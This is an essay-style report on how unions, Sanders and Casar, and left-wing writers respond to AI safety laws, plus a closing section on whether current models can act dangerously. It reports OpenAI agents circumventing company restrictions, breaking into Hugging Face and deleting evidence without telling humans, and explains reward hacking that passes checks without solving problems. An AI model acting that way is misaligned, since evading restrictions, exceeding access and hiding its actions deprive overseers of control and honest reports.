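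In *Statement by New York State AFL-CIO President Mario Cilento*, Cilento told members that the change had come about "through your efforts". Unions helped, but a vote of 99 to 1 needed nearly every Republican. Republican governors and many state attorneys general of both parties had objected to losing their own powers. Unions won most decisively on AI when conservatives wanted the same thing for other reasons.

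President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law. It would freeze state laws about AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Tech Times described the response as a revolt and named labor unions among those reacting. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

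This proposal was harder to judge than the ten-year freeze. A limit on laws about developing AI would mainly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and might leave rules for employers in place. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risk could also see some merit in it, since neither California nor New York requires audits. Still, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions have a practical reason to oppose even a narrow freeze. Their workplace bills depend on state legislatures, and Congress could freeze those bills more easily after freezing other state laws.

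Unions and safety groups could oppose each other if a future federal bill offered strong rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding state workplace laws. So far, the companies' allies in Congress have not offered enough on safety to test the alliance. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were passing more AI laws despite the president's warning.

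### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is the part of frontier safety law that fits most easily into what unions already do. When SB 53 passed the state senate 37–0 in May 2025, it contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The rules on safety frameworks and incident reports came later. The whistleblower section went into the state's Labor Code, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53*.

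The California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that whistleblowers need protection because governments seldom have the expertise to evaluate frontier AI models without inside information, and employees may see a danger that outsiders would miss. In the version the committee considered, an employee who sued for retaliation had to show that speaking up had probably contributed to the punishment. The company then had to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. This is meant to help employees when the company hasn't written down its real reason for punishing them, a problem familiar to union representatives who have handled unfair dismissals.

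More than 120 current and former employees of AI companies supported SB 1047, which would also have protected employees who reported risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including easier access to biological weapons. A socialist who thinks these risks are exaggerated can still agree that companies should not be able to fire employees for reporting them.

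However, SB 53 as signed protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so someone in his position might not be covered. New York's law contains no such protection. Cooley attributes its removal to the 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that legislators had already taken it out of an earlier draft. MultiState is probably right, since it has an explanation from Bores, whose office thought that New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct. The labor law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but a court might not consider the risk from an unfinished model specific.

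A union contract could do more than these laws. Most American union contracts let an employer discipline workers only for just cause, and this protection covers every member, whatever their job or complaint. Workers can also act together without waiting for an incident. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Maven targeting system, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which none of these laws would have required. Other companies took over the work, so the protest restrained only one firm.

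### What an alliance costs

Unions that support frontier safety laws have had some unlikely allies. SEIU and SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which Elon Musk also supported while his company SpaceX was suing to have the structure of the federal labor board declared unconstitutional. Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman who often sides with unions, opposed the bill. Supporters of SB 53 included Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which are part of a community that left-wing critics of effective altruism distrust.

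Supporting these bills has required little of unions, and the opponents were familiar. The California Chamber of Commerce, which unions face over wages and sick leave every year, opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53.

A labor federation can write letters supporting more bills than it can press a governor to sign, and California's unions have made clear which ones they want most. In February 2026, national and state union leaders came to Sacramento to warn Governor Gavin Newsom that their support for a 2028 presidential campaign depended on what he did about AI replacing and monitoring workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state federation, said in the California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* that technology billionaires were "trying to buy our government". The safety groups agree with her about that, but the unions threatened to withhold support over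 jobs and surveillance, and they made no comparable threat when they backed SB 1047.

I would not call this indifference to safety, because union leaders answer to members who can vote them out, and a member who has just lost a job to software will ask what the union did about it. Extinction would kill union members too, but it threatens everyone, so each organization has a reason to leave the problem to others.

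### Britain's Trades Union Congress

British unions have been more critical. In October 2023, just before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, helped organize an open letter to the prime minister. The signers complained that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on remote existential risks, on terms that suited AI companies. The AFL-CIO and UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, also signed.

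Six months later the TUC published its own draft law, which dealt entirely with employment. It would have required employers to assess the risks of AI systems before using them for important decisions about staff, consult unions about the systems, and explain the decisions to the people affected.

The letter treated extinction and work as competing for attention. Less than a year later, an AFL-CIO affiliate in California supported a bill that safety groups had written with catastrophes in mind. These positions can be reconciled, because the TUC was objecting to governments and companies discussing the danger at an event without unions, whereas Wiener and his sponsors asked unions for help and offered protection for employees in the same bill. Unions seem to care less about which risk comes first than about being included in the discussion.

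### Building trades and data centers

Construction unions stand to lose work if fewer data centers are built. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 such unions, has promoted data centers as a source of well-paid work, and local members have spoken at public hearings in favor of projects that residents oppose. A large site can employ hundreds of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for years during construction. It needs far fewer people once it is running, so these unions want new projects approved before current ones are finished.

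The Iron Workers nevertheless supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, which is consistent because testing models and reporting incidents do not reduce construction work. The moratorium on data centers that Sanders proposed in December 2025 would reduce it, and so would an international limit on training larger models if it lowered demand for computing power. A labor federation that endorsed either measure would be asking some of its members to give up work now to protect other members' jobs later.

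American unions have faced this kind of conflict before. Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union, knew that his members made products that poisoned them and their neighbors, and that they would defend those products if the alternative was unemployment. He proposed a "Superfund for workers" that would pay people's wages and tuition when the public needed their industry to shrink. Congress never created it. Advocates of a halt to data centers will need to offer ironworkers something similar to win their support.

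## Progressive politicians and socialist organizations

Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centers would take work away from those ironworkers, but he first proposed slowing AI down to protect other people's jobs. Within a year he was also warning of human extinction, and he now warns of both job losses and extinction in the same speech.

### From jobs to loss of control

In October 2025, Axios reported that Sanders saw AI as the next big fight in American politics, over protecting workers and spreading the industry's wealth. He had just appeared at a rally in Queens with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, where the crowd chanted "Tax the rich!" In December he told CNN that "you have got to slow this process down". According to RSN's *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development*, he asked how people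 would feed their families or pay the rent if there were no jobs, and complained that Congress had not seriously discussed it. This worry applies even if AI stays under human control, as long as it works well enough for employers to buy it.

In a Senate speech on February 25, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders said the country was at the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". A month later he introduced S. 4214, a bill that would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to its commerce committee on March 25. The first finding in the draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites experts' and industry leaders' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". The bill would also restrict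 exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect workers and to protect humanity from existential risk.

To support the moratorium, Sanders's office quoted AI executives who had said they would like to slow down. According to its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down. These statements support the bill less than they appear to, because it would stop construction only in the United States.

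Ocasio-Cortez, who backed the same proposal in the House, used the word "existential" more loosely. *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction* quotes her citing surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, then referring to "the existential harm AI poses to our society". All her examples are present harms, so she probably didn't mean extinction.

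Sanders kept returning to jobs. In May he said in Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) that the aim was "to replace human labor", and in June he introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund by taxing the stock of the largest AI companies. By August, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, he was calling on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control".

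### "Pause AI Development NOW"

Sanders (2026) published his fullest statement, *Pause AI Development NOW*, on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He opens with messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "Sacrifice final now", and asks whether they came from heroic soldiers. This is effective rhetoric, but a language model can write like a soldier without having a soldier's loyalties. The facts he gives next are more relevant to loss of control. The agents got around the company's restrictions and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some deleted evidence, and none told a human what was happening. Sanders admits that he is not a computer scientist and is repeating what others have told him.

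Sanders then cites Amodei's statement in January that AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control". He also cites a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at the leading companies that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and Elon Musk's statement that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He argues that if the industry's leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, society would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

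The premise somewhat overstates these quotations, since a system that is difficult to control is not yet out of control, and Musk was making a forecast. But the argument also holds with the weaker premise that companies cannot reliably control what they have already built. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it acknowledged that highly capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

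Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. She noted that he was siding with "doomers" against people who regard doomerism as another form of hype. Bender and Hanna had made that complaint about him in the spring. Sanders largely accepts AI executives' descriptions of their technology, but he uses those descriptions to argue for stopping the executives rather than to promote their products.

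He also organized a briefing for his colleagues in mid-September. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google so he could speak about the risks, among the scheduled speakers.

### The oligarchs

Sanders holds the same people responsible for the threats of unemployment and extinction. He ends his September statement by saying that the public must decide humanity's future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." In 2025 he had mostly asked who would get the money from AI. By September 2026 he was also asking who had the right to take the risk, and his answer to both questions was that a few owners were deciding for everyone else.

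This lets him address people who disagree about the technology. A warehouse worker who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still object to billionaires deciding whether her job exists. But the two fears call for different remedies. A tax on AI companies could replace a laid-off worker's income, but it wouldn't help people regain control of a system that had escaped them.

Sanders's bills could work against each other. If the wealth fund he proposed in June kept shares in AI companies, the public would profit as those companies grew, but his September bill would ban the product they are counting on for that growth. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and Alaskans have been reluctant to leave the oil in the ground. The public could still accept lower returns in exchange for safety, but Sanders would have to persuade people to do so.

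In a Senate speech on December 1, Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency". *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said AI could harm the economy, job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and that there was "a real possibility" it would escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

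Sanders compared AI with unsafe toys and with restaurant food that makes people sick, both of which would bring in the authorities. The comparison supports regulation, but in it regulators act after someone has been hurt, which would be too late to prevent extinction. Medicines are a better comparison because a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Sanders's bill takes this approach.

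He had weaker evidence for suggesting that recent outages in banking, air travel and email might mark the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. If that is right, they are evidence that the infrastructure is fragile, but they tell us little about AI.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, are the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On September 3 they announced it as "forthcoming legislation", before the full text was public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill on September 23, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In December Giella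 listed Sanders as its sponsor, and Sanders was still asking his colleagues to pass it. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets, so the sponsors will have to start again unless this one passes by early January 2027.

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. A board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice.

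Individuals who violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means a government forces a company to dissolve. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the United States could use export controls to keep others from building it.

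The sponsors say part of this would hold the companies to promises they had already made. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI had made a similar promise, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

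### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders's September statement defines superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. The official summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a much broader definition, which covers two kinds of system. The first can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

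A system that only matches people is closer to what most writers call AGI. The summary also doesn't specify whether it means an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Walker reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, a court that read "match or exceed" literally might find that the ban already covered a product on sale.

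When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, the Associated Press and Roll Call both described it as banning AI that exceeds human ability and did not mention AI that only matches it. The reporters may just have been paraphrasing, but the difference would determine whether the law bans a future technology or a current one.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A prosecutor could argue that agents that deleted evidence of their actions were already able to deceive humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomes the medical breakthroughs AI may bring. Whether the bill would allow the systems behind those breakthroughs depends on how much deception or self-modification counts as a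 precursor characteristic, which the term itself does not specify.

### Who supports it

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support doesn't show that they are right, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to promote their employers' central project, since the bill would ban it.

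Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety organization Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the ban. He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach." On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but that companies could ignore them.

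Cappelletti judged the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders responded by citing Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative" who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

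The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections improves the bill's prospects less than it might seem, because many leading Democrats have avoided the subject.

### Casar and the cautious Democrats

Casar's emphasis changed much as Sanders's did. In May, promoting his own tax on AI, he said in Axios' *AI+ Government* that the technology might make "a few billionaires richer" and cost millions of people their jobs. On September 15, at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, he called for an end to the AI arms race and said that "we all still breathe the same air", according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). He was adapting John F. Kennedy's speech of June 1963, which argued for peace with the Soviet Union and announced talks on a nuclear test ban.

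Other progressives have proposed less than a ban. When the bill came out, Ro Khanna, the California congressman who had opposed SB 1047, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could let both countries keep building more powerful systems under supervision, which Sanders's ban would prohibit.

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's demand that companies stop building machines people cannot control. Only one answered directly and none embraced the idea, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, then talked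 about energy. Of the possible candidates, only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported even a pause on data centers, to varying degrees.

The others had reasons for caution. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*, an anonymous House staffer warned that simply condemning data centers could make Democrats look "myopic and one-sided". Consultants said that some in the party feared losing more support in Silicon Valley. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought caution was the bigger risk, because a Republican such as JD Vance could endorse a moratorium first.

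The survey took place before Coxon's resignation, and some positions soon changed. In August Senator Chris Murphy's office pointed Axios to a post in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash", but in September he denounced the AI race itself. Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Neither measure bans superintelligence. Progressives in Congress want the issue to be a priority for the party's presidential candidates, and Sanders said the candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

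### Attacks from the left

The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) objected that Sanders had shared a platform at the assembly with Steve Bannon and with Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Union leaders Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers also attended. The site saw the event as the start of an alliance between the Democratic left, the "union bureaucracy" and the fascist right.

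The site represents more than the small American party that passed the resolution on AI in August. Its publisher, the International Committee of the Fourth International, is a Trotskyist body with parties in Britain, Germany, Australia and Sri Lanka. The site's objection mainly concerns the people Sanders associates with, but a shared platform is weak evidence of an alliance. Sanders and Bannon agree about data centers and superintelligence but little else.

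A week later, the World Socialist Web Site's *Silence of the lambs* (2026) accused the Democratic Socialists of America of covering up for Sanders by saying nothing about Bannon. The DSA, the country's largest socialist organization, is not a party, and most of its members who win office run as Democrats. Its New York City chapter was arguing about AI that autumn, but over a different event.

### The dispute in New York

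Mamdani, who won the mayoral election in November 2025, is the chapter's best-known member. On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's post, he told reporters at City Hall that the recent news about AI was "incredibly alarming". In *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, Edwards (2026) observed that Mamdani was not very specific about what the city could do. The city can do little about how companies in California train their models.

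Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, then called a hearing on AI's dangers for October 5. It was a rare meeting of the Committee of the Whole, in which the entire council takes part. She invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google, and introduced a set of AI bills.

The chapter's Tech Action working group organized a rally under the slogan "Listen to New Yorkers, Not Billionaires". On its event page, New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026), it attributed the hearing to a "media firestorm" over claims that AI could kill everyone, and urged the council to pass existing bills against "real harms, right now". The group also helped people write testimony. DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) tells them they don't have to be experts and suggests that they describe how AI already affects them. Its topics include:

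- facial recognition and license-plate cameras that help the police and immigration agents;
- higher electric bills because of data centers;
- software that screens job applicants, monitors workers or gives employers an excuse to fire them;
- prices that algorithms adjust, from bananas to Uber drivers' pay;
- AI in schools, and retirement savings invested in an AI bubble;
- the targeting systems behind the bombing of a school in Iran.

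The group's best argument is that New York can restrict its police department's cameras and decide which software its schools use, but no city can ban superintelligence. A council member who fully accepted the extinction warning could still conclude that the city's time was better spent on the local items. But the group also raises military targeting, over which the council has no more authority than it has over frontier models.

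Tech Action's argument is weaker where it says that industry leaders predict extinction "in the distant future". Coxon had written that people in the industry thought it might come before the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. The group may think these dates absurd, but a distant danger is easier to put off than one that might come within ten years.

It also complained that Menin was giving the executives a platform to shape their own regulation. But according to its event page, only Meta had agreed to send a representative without the threat of a subpoena. Companies that wanted to use talk of extinction to write the rules would presumably have been more eager to attend.

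At the New York City Council hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk, according to Stan (2026) in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. Former AI researchers warned the council that humanity might lose control. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that insiders called for greater oversight. These insiders were a separate group from the billionaires in Tech Action's slogan and the ordinary New Yorkers who described their electric bills. In *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, McDonough (2026) described a council that wanted to be at the forefront of AI regulation.

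In *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*, an October 21 report for Semafor, Capelouto (2026) wrote that the chapter's members agree the industry is bad but "disagree on why". This fits the contrast between Mayor Mamdani, who found the September warnings alarming, and the Tech Action working group, which treated them as a distraction from the harms its members wanted to discuss.

The disagreement between Sanders and Tech Action is narrower than it sounds, since Sanders also opposes almost everything on Tech Action's list, and a city law on police cameras would not interfere with a federal ban on superintelligence. The two sides compete mainly for volunteers' time and the public's attention. Sanders lists the present harms first and then calls extinction his greatest fear, while Tech Action mentions extinction only to turn the discussion to other issues.

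### Polls and ballots

In his December speech, Sanders claimed public support and said that recent votes on data centers sent Congress "an unmistakable message". In November's midterms, voters had passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data-center development. In a Gallup poll that Giella cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. In August, a Fox News poll had found the same percentage of voters opposed.

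These results measure opposition to nearby construction. People may object to higher electric bills, noise, water use or the loss of farmland, and someone who votes against a data center in her county may be happy to use one in the next county. The ballot measures are also a poor sample of the country, because they tend to appear where opponents have organized. Politicians of both parties have responded to the opposition. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one. Supporting a local pause did not commit either of them to a view on superintelligence.

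A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC at the University of Chicago found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

Only one of these polls, by Politico, asked about extinction. About two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That is strong evidence that the idea has spread beyond the industry and its critics, but it doesn't show how worried people are, because one respondent may call a 1 percent chance moderate and another 30 percent. People can also believe in a risk without thinking about it when they vote, and none of these polls asked whether they would support a law that sent AI developers to prison.

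## Can current AI systems act in dangerous ways?

Polls can measure how many Americans think advanced AI might destroy humanity, but they can't show whether those people are right. Writers on the left describe current AI systems in incompatible ways. Emily Bender sees programs that string words together, while David Futrelle sees agents that already escape their makers' control. Incidents and experiments can settle part of this disagreement. The rest is about what words like "understand" and "goal" mean, and writers often use a definition to answer a question about facts.

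### From predicting words to taking actions

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. During training it reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of France is Paris". The loss is 0.22 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 if it gave "Paris" only 0.01. The training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the loss a little smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words.

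Predicting text well can take more than knowledge of grammar. A model that has to predict what follows "48 × 17 =" will do better if it can multiply.

Developers then train the model by reinforcement. The model writes a whole answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first the scores mostly reflected which answers people preferred. Developers now also use mathematics and programming problems that software can check automatically. A model trained this way is no longer trained only to predict the most likely next word, since an unusual solution gets full marks if it passes the check. The model can also get full marks with a trick that passes the check without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

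Companies turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes. The software adds the result of each command to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. The model produces only text, but the software can delete a file if the model writes a command to do so.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues that the pause letter cited. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how often they occur together in its training data, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to assuming that anyone who writes fluent sentences means something by them. The description has held up well as a warning against trusting fluent text. The analyst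 whose chatbot invented a nuclear cargo for a Chinese ship made this mistake.

A year earlier, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made a stronger claim. They distinguished form, the marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects those marks and sounds to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In a sentence that Transformer quotes, they argued that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages of the two people stranded there. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no useful answer because it knows nothing of bears or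 sticks.

Today's chatbots give passable advice about bears. That is evidence against the story as a forecast but not against its principle, because Bender can reply that the chatbot has produced useful form without understanding it. She could say the same of any exam result or mathematical proof. Since no benchmark could refute the claim that a model lacks understanding, the claim can't predict how a model will perform on one. A hospital also can't use it to judge whether an agent can break into its network.

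The principle may not even cover current agents, because it concerns systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret the tests that come with computer code would have some grounding beyond form. Reinforcement training on programming problems provides a lot of this kind of grounding, since the model's code either runs or fails.

### The quarrel of February 2026

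Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *Transformer* that much of the left had mistaken Bender's philosophy for a measurement of what AI can do. He found similar descriptions of AI in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. According to the *New York Review*, for example, chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of existing text. He noticed that these descriptions depended on words like "just" and "simply".

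He compared them to an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere and so is too scarce to warm the planet. That argument fails because carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation, while nitrogen and oxygen molecules do not. He thought "It only predicts the next word" had a similar flaw, because describing a mechanism does not show that its effects are small.

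The analogy rebuts that inference but doesn't support much more. Physicists can calculate how much heat a given amount of carbon dioxide traps, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger language model will be able to do. Some of Kagan-Kans's other evidence is also weak. Fast-growing revenue shows that customers want a product, but they may want it for many reasons. He is more convincing when he compares skeptics' forecasts with what happened. In the fall of 2025, *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released markedly better models.

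Kagan-Kans also suggests why intelligent people might have got this wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had tended to leave universities for companies, partly because companies have the computing power. Kagan-Kans infers that industry has probably become too optimistic and academia too skeptical, and that the left listens mainly to academics. If so, a reader who listens only to company researchers will get too optimistic a view of progress.

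Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centers, to state laws, and to the popular 2023 strikes in which actors and screenwriters demanded limits on AI. He wondered whether people who accused the left of ignorance wanted to change the subject.

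These successes disprove the charge that the left has refused to engage with AI, at least in unions and legislatures. They don't show whether the left misdescribes the technology, as critics also charge, because a movement can defeat a data center while being wrong about what the computers inside could do.

In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Merchant (2026) told worried readers in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI would not go rogue and kill them. He called the technology sophisticated and potentially disruptive, especially in cybersecurity, but argued that AI systems had hacked companies because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to".

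Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though for a different reason. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that whether AGI is near makes no political difference, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a program for "both what it is now and what it could be". She attributes much of the left's recent success to the "almost comically villainous" way AI billionaires talk. She complains that the left answers people's fears about their children and their sense of self with governance frameworks, and says it can't offer anything better while it insists that the technology is unimportant.

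This is sensible advice about rules for employers, which are worth having whatever AI can do in five years. It works less well for the Sanders-Casar bill, because a legislator deciding whether to threaten developers with 20 years in prison needs some view on whether what the developers are trying to build is possible.

### Whether a model needs goals to be dangerous

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour makes a more precise objection than the comparison to autocomplete. He describes a language model as "a fixed function that iterates whenever it is used", without subjectivity or any active existence between uses. Researchers ascribe goals to it because doing so predicts its output well in the circumstances they have tested. An ascribed goal is therefore only a summary of regular behavior and doesn't cause anything. The extinction argument depends on goals that cause behavior and give rise to further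 goals, such as staying switched on, and he accuses its proponents of treating ascribed goals as if they were goals of this kind.

His thermostat example supports him. People may say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but they could describe the switch instead without losing any information. If someone opens a window, the thermostat can only keep the heating on.

A chess program is a harder case because, although it too is a fixed function with no inner life, nobody could list its responses in advance. An opponent predicts it best by assuming that it will find a good move, and if he blocks one line of attack, it will find another. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself. Nobody told it to protect its queen, but it learned to do so because losing the queen usually leads to losing the game. The final goal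 of winning thus produced the further goal of protecting the queen, in a machine without subjectivity. "Winning" is shorthand for what a chess program's calculations do, but those calculations have real effects, including the defeat of grandmasters.

The chess program is harmless because it can act only on the board, and it will never stop anyone from unplugging it. A software agent also searches for ways around obstacles, but it acts on computer systems, which may include the machine it runs on, the records of its work and the program that scores it. It also has some of the persistence that Seymour says a model lacks. The model is still a fixed function, but its input grows to include everything the agent has done, so each step builds on the last.

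To be dangerous, a system must reliably steer toward an outcome when conditions change, in a setting where the outcome or the route to it can hurt people. Whether anything in the system deserves the name "goal" is a separate question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intentional stance" that Seymour borrows, used chess computers as an example. He thought that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does, there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

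Seymour also suggests that "goal" could sensibly refer to the loss function. But the loss function shapes a model during training and plays no part when someone uses the model. It shapes the model much as an exam shapes how students study. Some students learn the subject and others learn to guess what the examiner wants, and both groups may get similar marks.

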